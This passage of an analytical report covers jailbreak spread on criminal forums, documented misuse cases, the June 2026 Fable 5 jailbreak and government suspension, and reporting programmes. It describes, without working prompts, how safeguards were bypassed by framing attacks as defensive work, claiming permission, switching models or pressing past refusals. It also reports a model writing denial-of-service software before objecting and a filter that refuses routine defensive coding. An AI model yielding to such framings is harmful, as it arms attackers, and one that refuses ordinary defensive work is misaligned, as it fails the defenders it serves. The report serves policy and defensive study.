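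Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from the larger families on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five succeeded at least 95% of the time on both models. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though tests on a single version of each model can't show whether it worked that whole time. On the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, 39 of the 55 succeeded less than 10% of the time, although light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 48% to 86%. Some of the test questions were mild, such as requests for legal advice, and GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of all the test questions without a jailbreak.

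### Criminal forums since then

The largest later study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), covers criminals instead of jailbreak enthusiasts. Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms related to AI. They analysed 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the collection to July 2026.

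Forum users were periodically excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. Many asked for free access, but very few discussed whether the products were useful. WormGPT, one of the best-known, never appeared in 25 or more threads at a time. No AI topic drew more than 100 threads in a month. This monthly figure is too low because the sorting software failed to classify 44% of the threads in a test set from AI-themed boards, but even twice as many threads would be few for an archive of this size.

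Hughes and colleagues found that low-skill users gained little from AI coding tools, because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. Skilled users gained more, mostly in routine programming. Newcomers to cybercrime also value the company and status that come with learning from other people, which a chatbot doesn't provide. This suggests that word of mouth (q in the Bass equation) matters more in these communities than outside sources (p).

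Security companies describe faster growth. According to BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), AI-powered attacks came up only in isolated posts before 2025, but at least seven criminal forums now have threads devoted to them. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub, Telegram and marketplaces between July 2025 and July 2026. Some users had moved from single prompts to repeatable routines that try several models, while others still shared prompts from 2023.

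More threads don't necessarily mean more successful misuse, so these accounts are compatible with Hughes and colleagues' findings. The companies also sell protection against the threats they describe, which, Hughes and colleagues note, gives them a reason to present small experiments as a major trend. Forum archives may instead understate misuse. Someone with a reliable jailbreak may see no reason to post it, as the secretive Discord users showed, so public threads probably over-represent people asking for help.

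### Whether techniques start on forums or in papers

In the dated examples, jailbreaks moved from forums to papers. The oldest of the large families in Shen and colleagues' collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, spread to other communities about a month later, and was in their paper by the end of the year. The prompts on JailbreakChat, which date from February 2023 onwards, went into the same paper and then into *JailbreaksOverTime* two years later. Hughes and colleagues describe a third case, in which researchers led by Lin tested jailbroken services on sale in 2023. None of these works documents a jailbreak that began in a paper and later appeared on a forum.

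The count of three to nothing is weak evidence of the true ratio, because researchers have to state where their data came from and forum users don't cite papers. Both groups may also be copying from X, where Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers publish their findings. Techniques can also pass from forums to researchers and back, because researchers who publish a collection of forum prompts make them easier for other forum users to find.

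Hughes and colleagues argue that cybercrime techniques generally spread in the other direction. Criminals rarely invent new kinds of attack because they lack the money and research skills, so they mostly adapt what universities, security companies and governments have developed. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language are a plausible exception, because anyone with a chatbot and some patience can experiment, and novices in Yu and colleagues' study succeeded without reading anything. Attacks that need heavy computation or access to a model's internals should follow the usual pattern. The direction of spread may therefore depend on the type of jailbreak, and the 2023 collections consist almost entirely of the type that amateurs can write.

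A proper test would start with a list of techniques rather than with known cases. Researchers could draw techniques at random from a catalogue of papers such as Promptfoo's and search for each in the archive that Hughes and colleagues used, which academics can license. They would then draw techniques from the forums and search for each in the papers. They would have to match techniques by mechanism, because wording changes as people pass a jailbreak on. They would also have to record when each idea first became public anywhere, including on X. If techniques spread equally in both directions, about half of the matched ones would appear first on a forum. With 30 matches, at least 21 would have to run in the same direction for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

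Timing can't prove copying, because two people can have the same idea independently and a paper may take months to write. Stronger evidence would be a jump in forum discussion of a technique in the days after a preprint appeared, and another after a popular feed covered it, with no similar jump for techniques still under embargo.

### From tutorial to product in about three months

The clearest case of someone packaging jailbreaks for others is a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), an account from the security company Cato Networks, describes Trim's first post, a tutorial dated 13 March 2026 on six techniques for getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Trim wrote that his income depended on the techniques and that he was sharing them to build a reputation. Another user replied in detail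 to confirm that they worked.

On 21 June Trim announced a tool that scans websites for weaknesses, built around a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8. The tool also used GLM-5, a model from another developer, and 14 conventional scanning programs. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the tutorial to 31 March, which would put it 82 days before the announcement instead of 100.

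Trim had the skill to assemble and market a working platform, but his customers could be low-skill users because the tool was advertised as producing a finished report on any website in under ten minutes. He presented the jailbreaks as his own tested methods and said that the hidden instructions steering Claude came from a leaked set written for Claude Fable 5. Maor does not connect any of the six techniques to a paper. If some did come from research, Trim's customers would be using published work indirectly, through his tool, and would not need a feed or a summary.

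Maor names no victims. Calling the tool commercially deployed also overstates the evidence, because Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers in a June post and asked for partners to help make money from it. The conventional scanners would find many weaknesses on their own, so it is unclear how much the jailbroken model added. Still, the case shows that one capable person can, within a few months, turn a set of jailbreaks into something much easier to use.

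### Training within Boko Haram

The most serious reports of harm come from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. Her study drew on 57 face-to-face interviews (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*), held in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

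Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said that foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use and jailbreak chatbots. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session, and according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the trainers used a projector for demonstrations. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, adds that the trainers supplied laptops with software to hide and encrypt traffic. The rival faction said it had received training through other jihadist contacts.

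Both factions then set up AI units. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots and passed their questions to commanders or to the unit, whose members queried the chatbots and sent back advice. When a chatbot refused, trained users worked around the refusal, asked the foreign trainers for help or switched to another account. Only a few people therefore had to learn a jailbreak for a large organisation to benefit from it.

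Interviewees said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and coordinate attacks by smaller groups. HSToday notes that the study did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The advice was not always good. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to work out how to jump trenches on motorcycles, as in a film, and that 18 fighters died in training while eight made the jump.

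Interviews can reveal activity that never appears on a public forum, although former fighters may misremember details or overstate what their group could do. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as concluding that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards". The study did not test whether their methods would still work. However, according to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

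The immediate source of the technique is unusually clear in this case because a trainer taught it in person. Where the trainers learned it is unknown. Juelich thinks the know-how spreads through the same routes that have long carried weapons skills and drone knowledge between armed groups. Rules on research papers would affect that spread only if the trainers relied on papers.

### What criminals' own chat logs contain

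Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has more direct evidence. Coding assistants keep records on the machines that run them, and the group collected many that criminals had left behind. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time, people claimed to have permission for what they were doing, and the model complied.

One user who knew little about programming got a model to write software for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. The model objected only after it had delivered a basic version. By then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but the logs contain no evidence that he attacked anyone with them. A Spanish-speaking user wanted to break into small apps on the messaging service Telegram. When the first model refused, he switched to one without safeguards, which he didn't need to jailbreak, and his AI agent copied records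 of more than 1,300 users from one app.

The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus were more capable. They designed it so that individual requests to the AI looked harmless, and used it to break into several organisations, mostly in South-East Asia. Cisco Talos concluded that an actor's existing skill largely determines what they gain from AI. Novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but struggled to fix or extend them.

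That agrees with Hughes and colleagues on skill but not on safeguards. They credit safeguards with limiting the harm, while Cisco Talos saw safeguards achieve little. The difference may come from the samples. The logs come from people who were already using AI for their projects, so we can't tell from them how many others gave up after a few refusals. They also come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and such people may use cruder methods than those who delete their logs.

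In one case, a French-speaking operator used AI to gather public research on React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, and to expand public exploit code into a system for stealing passwords and keys. Cisco Talos rated the operator as a novice-to-intermediate programmer and found no sign of original research, yet the recovered files contained data from 54 targets. The research wasn't about jailbreaks, but people fear that jailbreak papers will be used in much the same way, with AI both summarizing the research and writing the code. No conversation with the AI survives, so nobody knows whether the operator had to get past any safeguards.

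AI developers also publish threat reports. Hughes and colleagues discuss an Anthropic report on cyber-espionage groups that used coding assistants to run common open-source tools on a larger scale. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Developers can see requests and refusals, but only for activity they detect on their own service. Outsiders generally cannot check the data.

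### Ready-made access

People who don't want to learn a jailbreak can pay for one. Group-IB, a security company, says jailbreak services on dark web forums cost $50 to $200 a month. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that chatbots sold under names such as WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation. Stolen or resold accounts are much cheaper, and Trim told his readers where to buy a key to Claude for $4.

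Most sellers appear to resell mainstream models. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes many criminal chatbots as little more than an interface that adds a jailbreak to the customer's request and sends it to OpenAI. Cato Networks traced other products to models from xAI and Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. Lin's group found that 212 services depended on eight underlying ones, so a developer who blocked one of the eight could have disabled more than 26 products on average.

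Buyers of criminal chatbots often don't get what they pay for. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports so much fraud among sellers that many criminals prefer to jailbreak legitimate models themselves. Advertisements for criminal chatbots are therefore poor evidence of what buyers can do.

Claims about new models need the same caution. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes a forum user who claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 on 10 June 2026, a day after its release, and shared the jailbreak with instructions. ZeroFox did not say that it had tested the claim. If the claim was true, the jailbreak reached a criminal forum before any researcher could plausibly have written and publicised a paper on that model, although older papers may have supplied the idea.

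A working market for jailbreaks would weaken the link between publicity and misuse in one respect, because sellers have a reason to keep useful techniques from competitors and developers. It would also give low-skill users access to techniques they had never heard of. A feed that alerted 20 sellers to a new jailbreak could then matter more than one that alerted thousands of casual readers.

### How many cases lead back to published research

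The table lists the seven best-documented cases above.

| Case | Skill of the actor | Known source of the jailbreak | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | Able to build and market a platform | His own methods, by his account, and leaked instructions | No victims named |
| Boko Haram | Selected commanders with outside coaching | Foreign trainers, whose sources are unknown | Former members report stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks |
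| Denial-of-service operator | Little programming knowledge | Simple claims of permission | Apparent control of nearly 2,000 televisions |
| Telegram app attacker | Not rated | None needed after a switch to an unrestricted model | Records of over 1,300 users copied |
| Hephaestus operators | Able to automate whole break-ins | Unknown | Several organisations compromised |
| React2Shell operator | Novice-to-intermediate programmer | Unknown, if the operator used one | Data taken from 54 targets |
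| Fable 5 claimant | Unknown | Own work, by the claimant's account | None |

Nobody has traced any of the seven to published research on jailbreaks. Only the React2Shell operator is known to have relied on any published research, and that research was about a software flaw.

Investigators have not traced any of the seven cases to a jailbreak paper. A paper is unlikely to have mattered to the denial-of-service operator, who used an excuse anyone could think of, or to the Telegram attacker, who succeeded with a model that had no safeguards. In the other five cases, the origin of the technique is unknown or rests on the actor's word, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to five. The seven are also not a random sample, since they are the cases that three security companies and one academic happened to find and thought worth describing.

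Investigators could narrow that range with fairly little work. Cato Networks has the text of Trim's tutorial and Cisco Talos has the recovered logs, so either could compare the techniques with dated papers and forum posts and publish the earliest match without describing the method. Threat reports routinely state which software flaw an attacker used and when it became public.

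## A jailbreak report that took a model offline

In June 2026, an unpublished jailbreak report helped persuade the US government to restrict one of the world's most capable AI models, although no known case of criminal misuse traces back to a jailbreak paper. Anthropic had built two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the same underlying model, which can find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Fable 5 was for the general public, so only its safeguards kept ordinary users from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. When Fable 5's filters detect a risky request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead.

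### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. On 10 June a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots along with what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. In its view, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, a familiar weakness of language models, but had not got past the separate filters that guard against the most dangerous misuse.

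Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable 5 and found a way to get help that its filters should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that Amazon shared its report with officials that evening, and that at least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning.

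Accounts of Friday, 12 June differ on details. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down over a national security threat it did not explain. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute deadline after the formal order instead.

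The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed a government licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, used a script to detect when the cutoff reached him and lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m.

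Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The model had been public for less than four days before the suspension, which lasted more than 18 days.

### The government's reasons

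Lutnick's letter is the most direct evidence of what the government feared. The government did not publish it, but reporters obtained copies. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that an unacceptable risk of that kind is one of the grounds on which the Commerce Department can demand a licence. But Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given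 it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, requested the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

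Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest on-the-record answer at a House hearing in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. Kessler said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for assessing models, and that other agencies had not reviewed the order because it did not need their review.

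Officials who spoke anonymously put more weight on Anthropic's conduct. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company first denied there was a real issue, while a source close to Anthropic says it never refused to resolve the problem. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to the controls only after "begging them for hours", a remark quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. On the officials' account, the government might have accepted a voluntary pause, and it punished Anthropic partly for refusing to take the report as seriously as they did.

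During the negotiations, the press also reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan attribute the demand to other press accounts, and Axios describes jailbreak-proof models as one option for ending the dispute. Neither account names an official who made the demand. Anthropic had said at launch that such safeguards were probably impossible. If the White House did insist on them, it settled for much less, because Anthropic's new filter targets one technique.

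When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, presumably the safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

### How serious the jailbreak was

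Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her a copy. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it outright to look for security problems. They then used one of a broad class of techniques that present a restricted task as legitimate defensive work. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repaired code.

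Moussouris argues that this was not a jailbreak, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. She also thinks no developer could remove the capability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic later added that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. She and Anthropic may be describing the same output, since a script that tests a security fix often has to attempt the attack the fix should stop, and an attacker can sometimes use the same code.

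The technique did get past a safeguard, however, which makes it a jailbreak in the usual sense. On 12 June, according to Axios, Anthropic told officials that the finding showed no flaw in its safety systems. On 30 June, the company acknowledged that the technique had reached into the safety margin, the probably harmless work that the filters block as a precaution. Its later position was therefore that the bypass was real but minor.

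To support that position, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could produce the same results. It reports that models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If Anthropic is right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

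Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and it chose the models and announced the results without the underlying data. Other experts broadly agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that other models could reproduce the findings. But Moussouris, who had read the report, wrote that her colleagues had not yet done so. In an Atlantic interview that Willison quotes, she said Anthropic was not paying her. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her reading deserves considerable weight, but she is only one reader, and one side of the dispute selected her.

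Anthropic's tests also don't show how much the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on harder problems. Publicly known flaws are a poor test because they may have appeared in the model's training data, and planted flaws may be easy to find. A better experiment, which neither side has published, would use difficult, undisclosed flaws to compare jailbroken Fable 5 with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The government's alarm would look justified if jailbroken Fable 5 matched Mythos 5, and Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor would look accurate if the jailbroken model did no better than Opus 4.8.

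This gap may explain why Anthropic's argument about weaker models did not persuade officials. One of them told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Someone who reasons this way worries about the abilities the filter is meant to block, and sees even a harmless bypass as a sign that a hostile intelligence service could find a worse one. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to any highly capable model with imperfect safeguards, so it gives no standard for deciding which jailbreak should lead to a suspension.

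According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards whose failure had helped lead to the order. But the wording is Anthropic's, and CAISI may have attached qualifications that the company left out.

### The private report and the public post

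The government seems to have reacted to a confidential report, but a public jailbreak claim may also have contributed. Anthropic understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak, and the detailed press accounts all begin with Amazon. But CyberScoop reports that claims from Amazon and from another cybersecurity researcher, whom it does not name, alarmed the administration. Pliny, who made the public claim, fits that description. Axios' account also leaves unclear whether the other five companies called to pass on Amazon's concern or to raise their own.

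Some officials wanted export controls before anyone reported a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. A few weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with such controls because a foreign telecommunications company with suspected links to China had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly ended that access when asked. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models.

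The scope of the order also suggests that Amazon's report triggered a decision some officials already favoured, rather than being its sole cause. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although a technique for getting past Fable 5's filters reveals little about a model that has fewer filters and was available only to approved partners. A similar report about a less capable model, or about a company on better terms with Washington, might have led only to a fix.

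Pliny's claim was easier for outsiders to examine than Amazon's report, which was not public. Anyone could read Pliny's screenshots and judge whether the answers contained anything dangerous, but only Anthropic could check its records to see which model had written them. It keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Moussouris had read Amazon's report, but the other experts who signed the open letter with her were apparently arguing about a document they had not seen.

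The technique also didn't stay secret for long, even though the report was private. The order brought the jailbreak to public attention, and Anthropic described it in general terms that same evening. Moussouris gave a more specific account within days. Both descriptions came out before the new filter was ready, and Fable 5 was still online when Anthropic published its own. Without the order, the technique would probably have attracted far less attention while Anthropic worked on a fix.

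The Bass equation suggests that an outage would do little to protect against low-skill users in that situation. At the illustrative rates used earlier for an embargoed jailbreak that outsiders can rediscover and share, only about 1% of possible users would have had the technique after 19 days. But the government said it was worried about foreign intelligence services, which do not depend on feeds or forums. Their access would depend on how hard the technique was to find, and Amazon's researchers needed at most a couple of days with the public model to find it.

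### What the fix cost

Anthropic says the new filter blocks over 99% of attempts at the reported technique. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and users see a notice when this happens. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model, and CyberScoop describes security workers joking on launch day about how often the model refused basic defensive tasks.

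The company did not say how many more harmless requests the new filter flags, and this figure could matter more than the 99%. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the filter catches 99% of those requests but also flags 1% of the others. It would then interrupt about 100 harmless requests for each attempt it stopped. If it flagged only 0.01% of harmless requests, it would interrupt about one for each attempt it stopped. Without the real rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the filter stops enough attempts to justify the harmless requests it interrupts.

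Moussouris is sure that it was not. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers can turn to open-weight and foreign models. She is probably right that the filter hurts defenders, but how much depends on the task. If Opus 4.8 can find the flaws in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, then diverting users to Opus 4.8 does little to hinder either defenders or attackers on work of that kind. The filter hurts defenders most on difficult code, where Fable 5 can do things that Opus 4.8 cannot, and this is also where blocking an attacker would be most valuable.

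The suspension also affected customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The objection was substantial because, as Mayer Brown points out, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. People use Fable 5 remotely in the same way. But Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not decide whether a jailbreak report can justify such an order.

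### Incentives after the suspension

AI developers now have a stronger reason to act quickly on a jailbreak report, even if they think it is minor. That pressure might be healthy if officials had suspended the model only because Anthropic seemed dismissive, since complaints about vendors responding slowly to vulnerability reports are longstanding. But the quickest way to satisfy an alarmed official is to block a wide range of requests. Moussouris thinks every American developer is now under pressure to install oversensitive filters to avoid being singled out.

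Developers also have a reason to involve the government earlier. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for giving officials access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use it. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials.

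Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks. The company also opened a new channel for jailbreak reports and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, describes coordination on future launches and the reporting of malicious use as conditions of Fable 5's return. Anthropic describes its commitments as voluntary and says they build on earlier cooperation.

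Because of these promises, a researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should now expect the government to hear about it. Some will welcome this because it makes the report harder to ignore. Others may hesitate to report if they want a quiet fix and fear that their finding will take a widely used product offline. Herrera and Nolan quote an Amazon engineer who said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

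Amazon first told the developer, as coordinated disclosure recommends. But Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to officials, so Anthropic had at most two days to respond before officials became involved. The new filter was ready about 19 days later. CERT/CC's original policy allowed software vendors 45 days before publication, and Project Zero allows 90. Both policies also assume that publication is the worst consequence a vendor faces from a report. If a report can get a product withdrawn, a company that finds a flaw in a competitor's model has a commercial reason to tell the government first. Amazon's interests were mixed, since it sells its own AI services but also had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls.

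Pliny had posted screenshots in June, but in July claimed to have a universal jailbreak and withheld it because of the political climate. If the technique works, withholding it keeps it from low-skill users. But outsiders can't test the claim, and unless Pliny told the developer privately, the developer has nothing specific to fix. Project Zero's early notices also omit technical details, but the vendor already has a full report and a deadline. Pliny's announcement alone is weak evidence that the suspension has discouraged researchers in general, and someone without a working jailbreak could have made the same claim.

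## What happens when someone tries to report a jailbreak

Most people who find a jailbreak can report it only through a form or an email address, if the developer offers either, whereas Amazon's chief executive could raise his researchers' jailbreak with the Treasury Secretary. Companies usually set out what they will accept in either a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, or a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts them without paying.

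### How many companies accept jailbreak reports

The largest audit of these programmes is by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They selected 264 companies from the AI product lists of the market research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' sites for ways to report a flaw. They found a bounty at 40% of the companies, an unpaid programme at 16% and little more than a contact address at 8%. The remaining 36% had no public route. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8% had none.

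Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks. Eight of these ruled out jailbreak reports and three accepted them, so about 1% of the companies expressly invited such reports. By contrast, every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it. In prompt injection, text planted by an attacker makes a model act against its user or operator. Piao and colleagues found that companies most readily accept reports of AI flaws when their security teams already handle the kind of damage involved.

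The 1% figure makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Some companies might accept a jailbreak under another heading, such as harmful output, which was in scope in 10 of 22 mentions. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may also still fix them, as the coding tool company Cursor had done with one that involved prompt injection. Many companies on Gartner's lists build on another developer's model and could not repair its safeguards. They could help most by forwarding the report to that developer, but few policies identify whose model the product uses.

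Policies that mention AI flaws tend to offer researchers better terms. Two-thirds include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of other policies, and 65% give a timetable for responding, compared with 31%. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules, so someone who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation.

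### How the policies match incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 incidents from before 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Each involved one of 47 companies whose policies they had studied. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content.

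Academic research was closer to the policies. Papers at four leading security conferences concentrated on technical attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data or copying a model by studying its answers. Companies were still slow to accept reports of these attacks. Researchers published the first model-copying attack in 2016, but no company accepted reports of one until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for attacks on language models. The software company Asana said in 2020 that it would consider reports of prompt injection, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

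The comparison with incidents is limited evidence about jailbreaks. The categories mostly describe the harm, and a toxic answer can follow an ordinary question as easily as a jailbreak. News reports also favour visible harms, so they seldom cover someone who quietly uses a jailbreak to prepare a crime. The data show that companies exclude many of the problems the public complains about, but not how often jailbreaks caused them.

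### Five problems with reporting forms

Longpre and colleagues examined fewer routes in more detail when they designed FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to several recipients. They compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They grouped their findings into five problems.

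People who find a jailbreak often don't know where to report it. Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who do find a form may struggle to tell whether it covers the jailbreak, because each organisation has its own definitions and categories. The information required also varies between forms. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one run by MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Yet most forms have no field for details that developers need, such as the model's version and whether the finder used it through a website or another company's product.

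Fourth, recipients rarely pass reports on, so a finder who wanted to tell Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC about the same flaw would have to complete at least 30 required fields on four forms (5 + 8 + 4 + 13). Finally, only one of the 12 systems gives guidance on sexual images of children, which are illegal even to possess. Without it, a well-meaning person who attaches evidence of a flaw in an image generator could be committing a crime.

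Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will. Without a publication date, a developer cannot tell how long it has to fix the flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who broke a usage rule to find a flaw.

Eight of the 12 systems, including the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, provide for coordination with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The security programmes' terms are a poor guide to the rules for jailbreaks, which are separate. The audit lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes as allowing public disclosure, but both companies' bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks heavily restrict it.

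Longpre and Appel had described many of the same obstacles in March 2025, when they summarised *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors from fields including law, security and machine learning. They singled out terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, because either ban could be read broadly enough to cover legitimate testing. They also objected to companies that offer only an email address for reports, because it is hard to stay anonymous over email while helping the developer reproduce and fix the flaw. As a result, they wrote, many researchers report nothing or tell only one of the affected companies. The FLARE-AI audit supports their account of the obstacles, though some of the same people worked on both projects. Neither project counted the reports that researchers decided not to make.

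### What five large developers accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the main developers' routes for jailbreaks in August 2026. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

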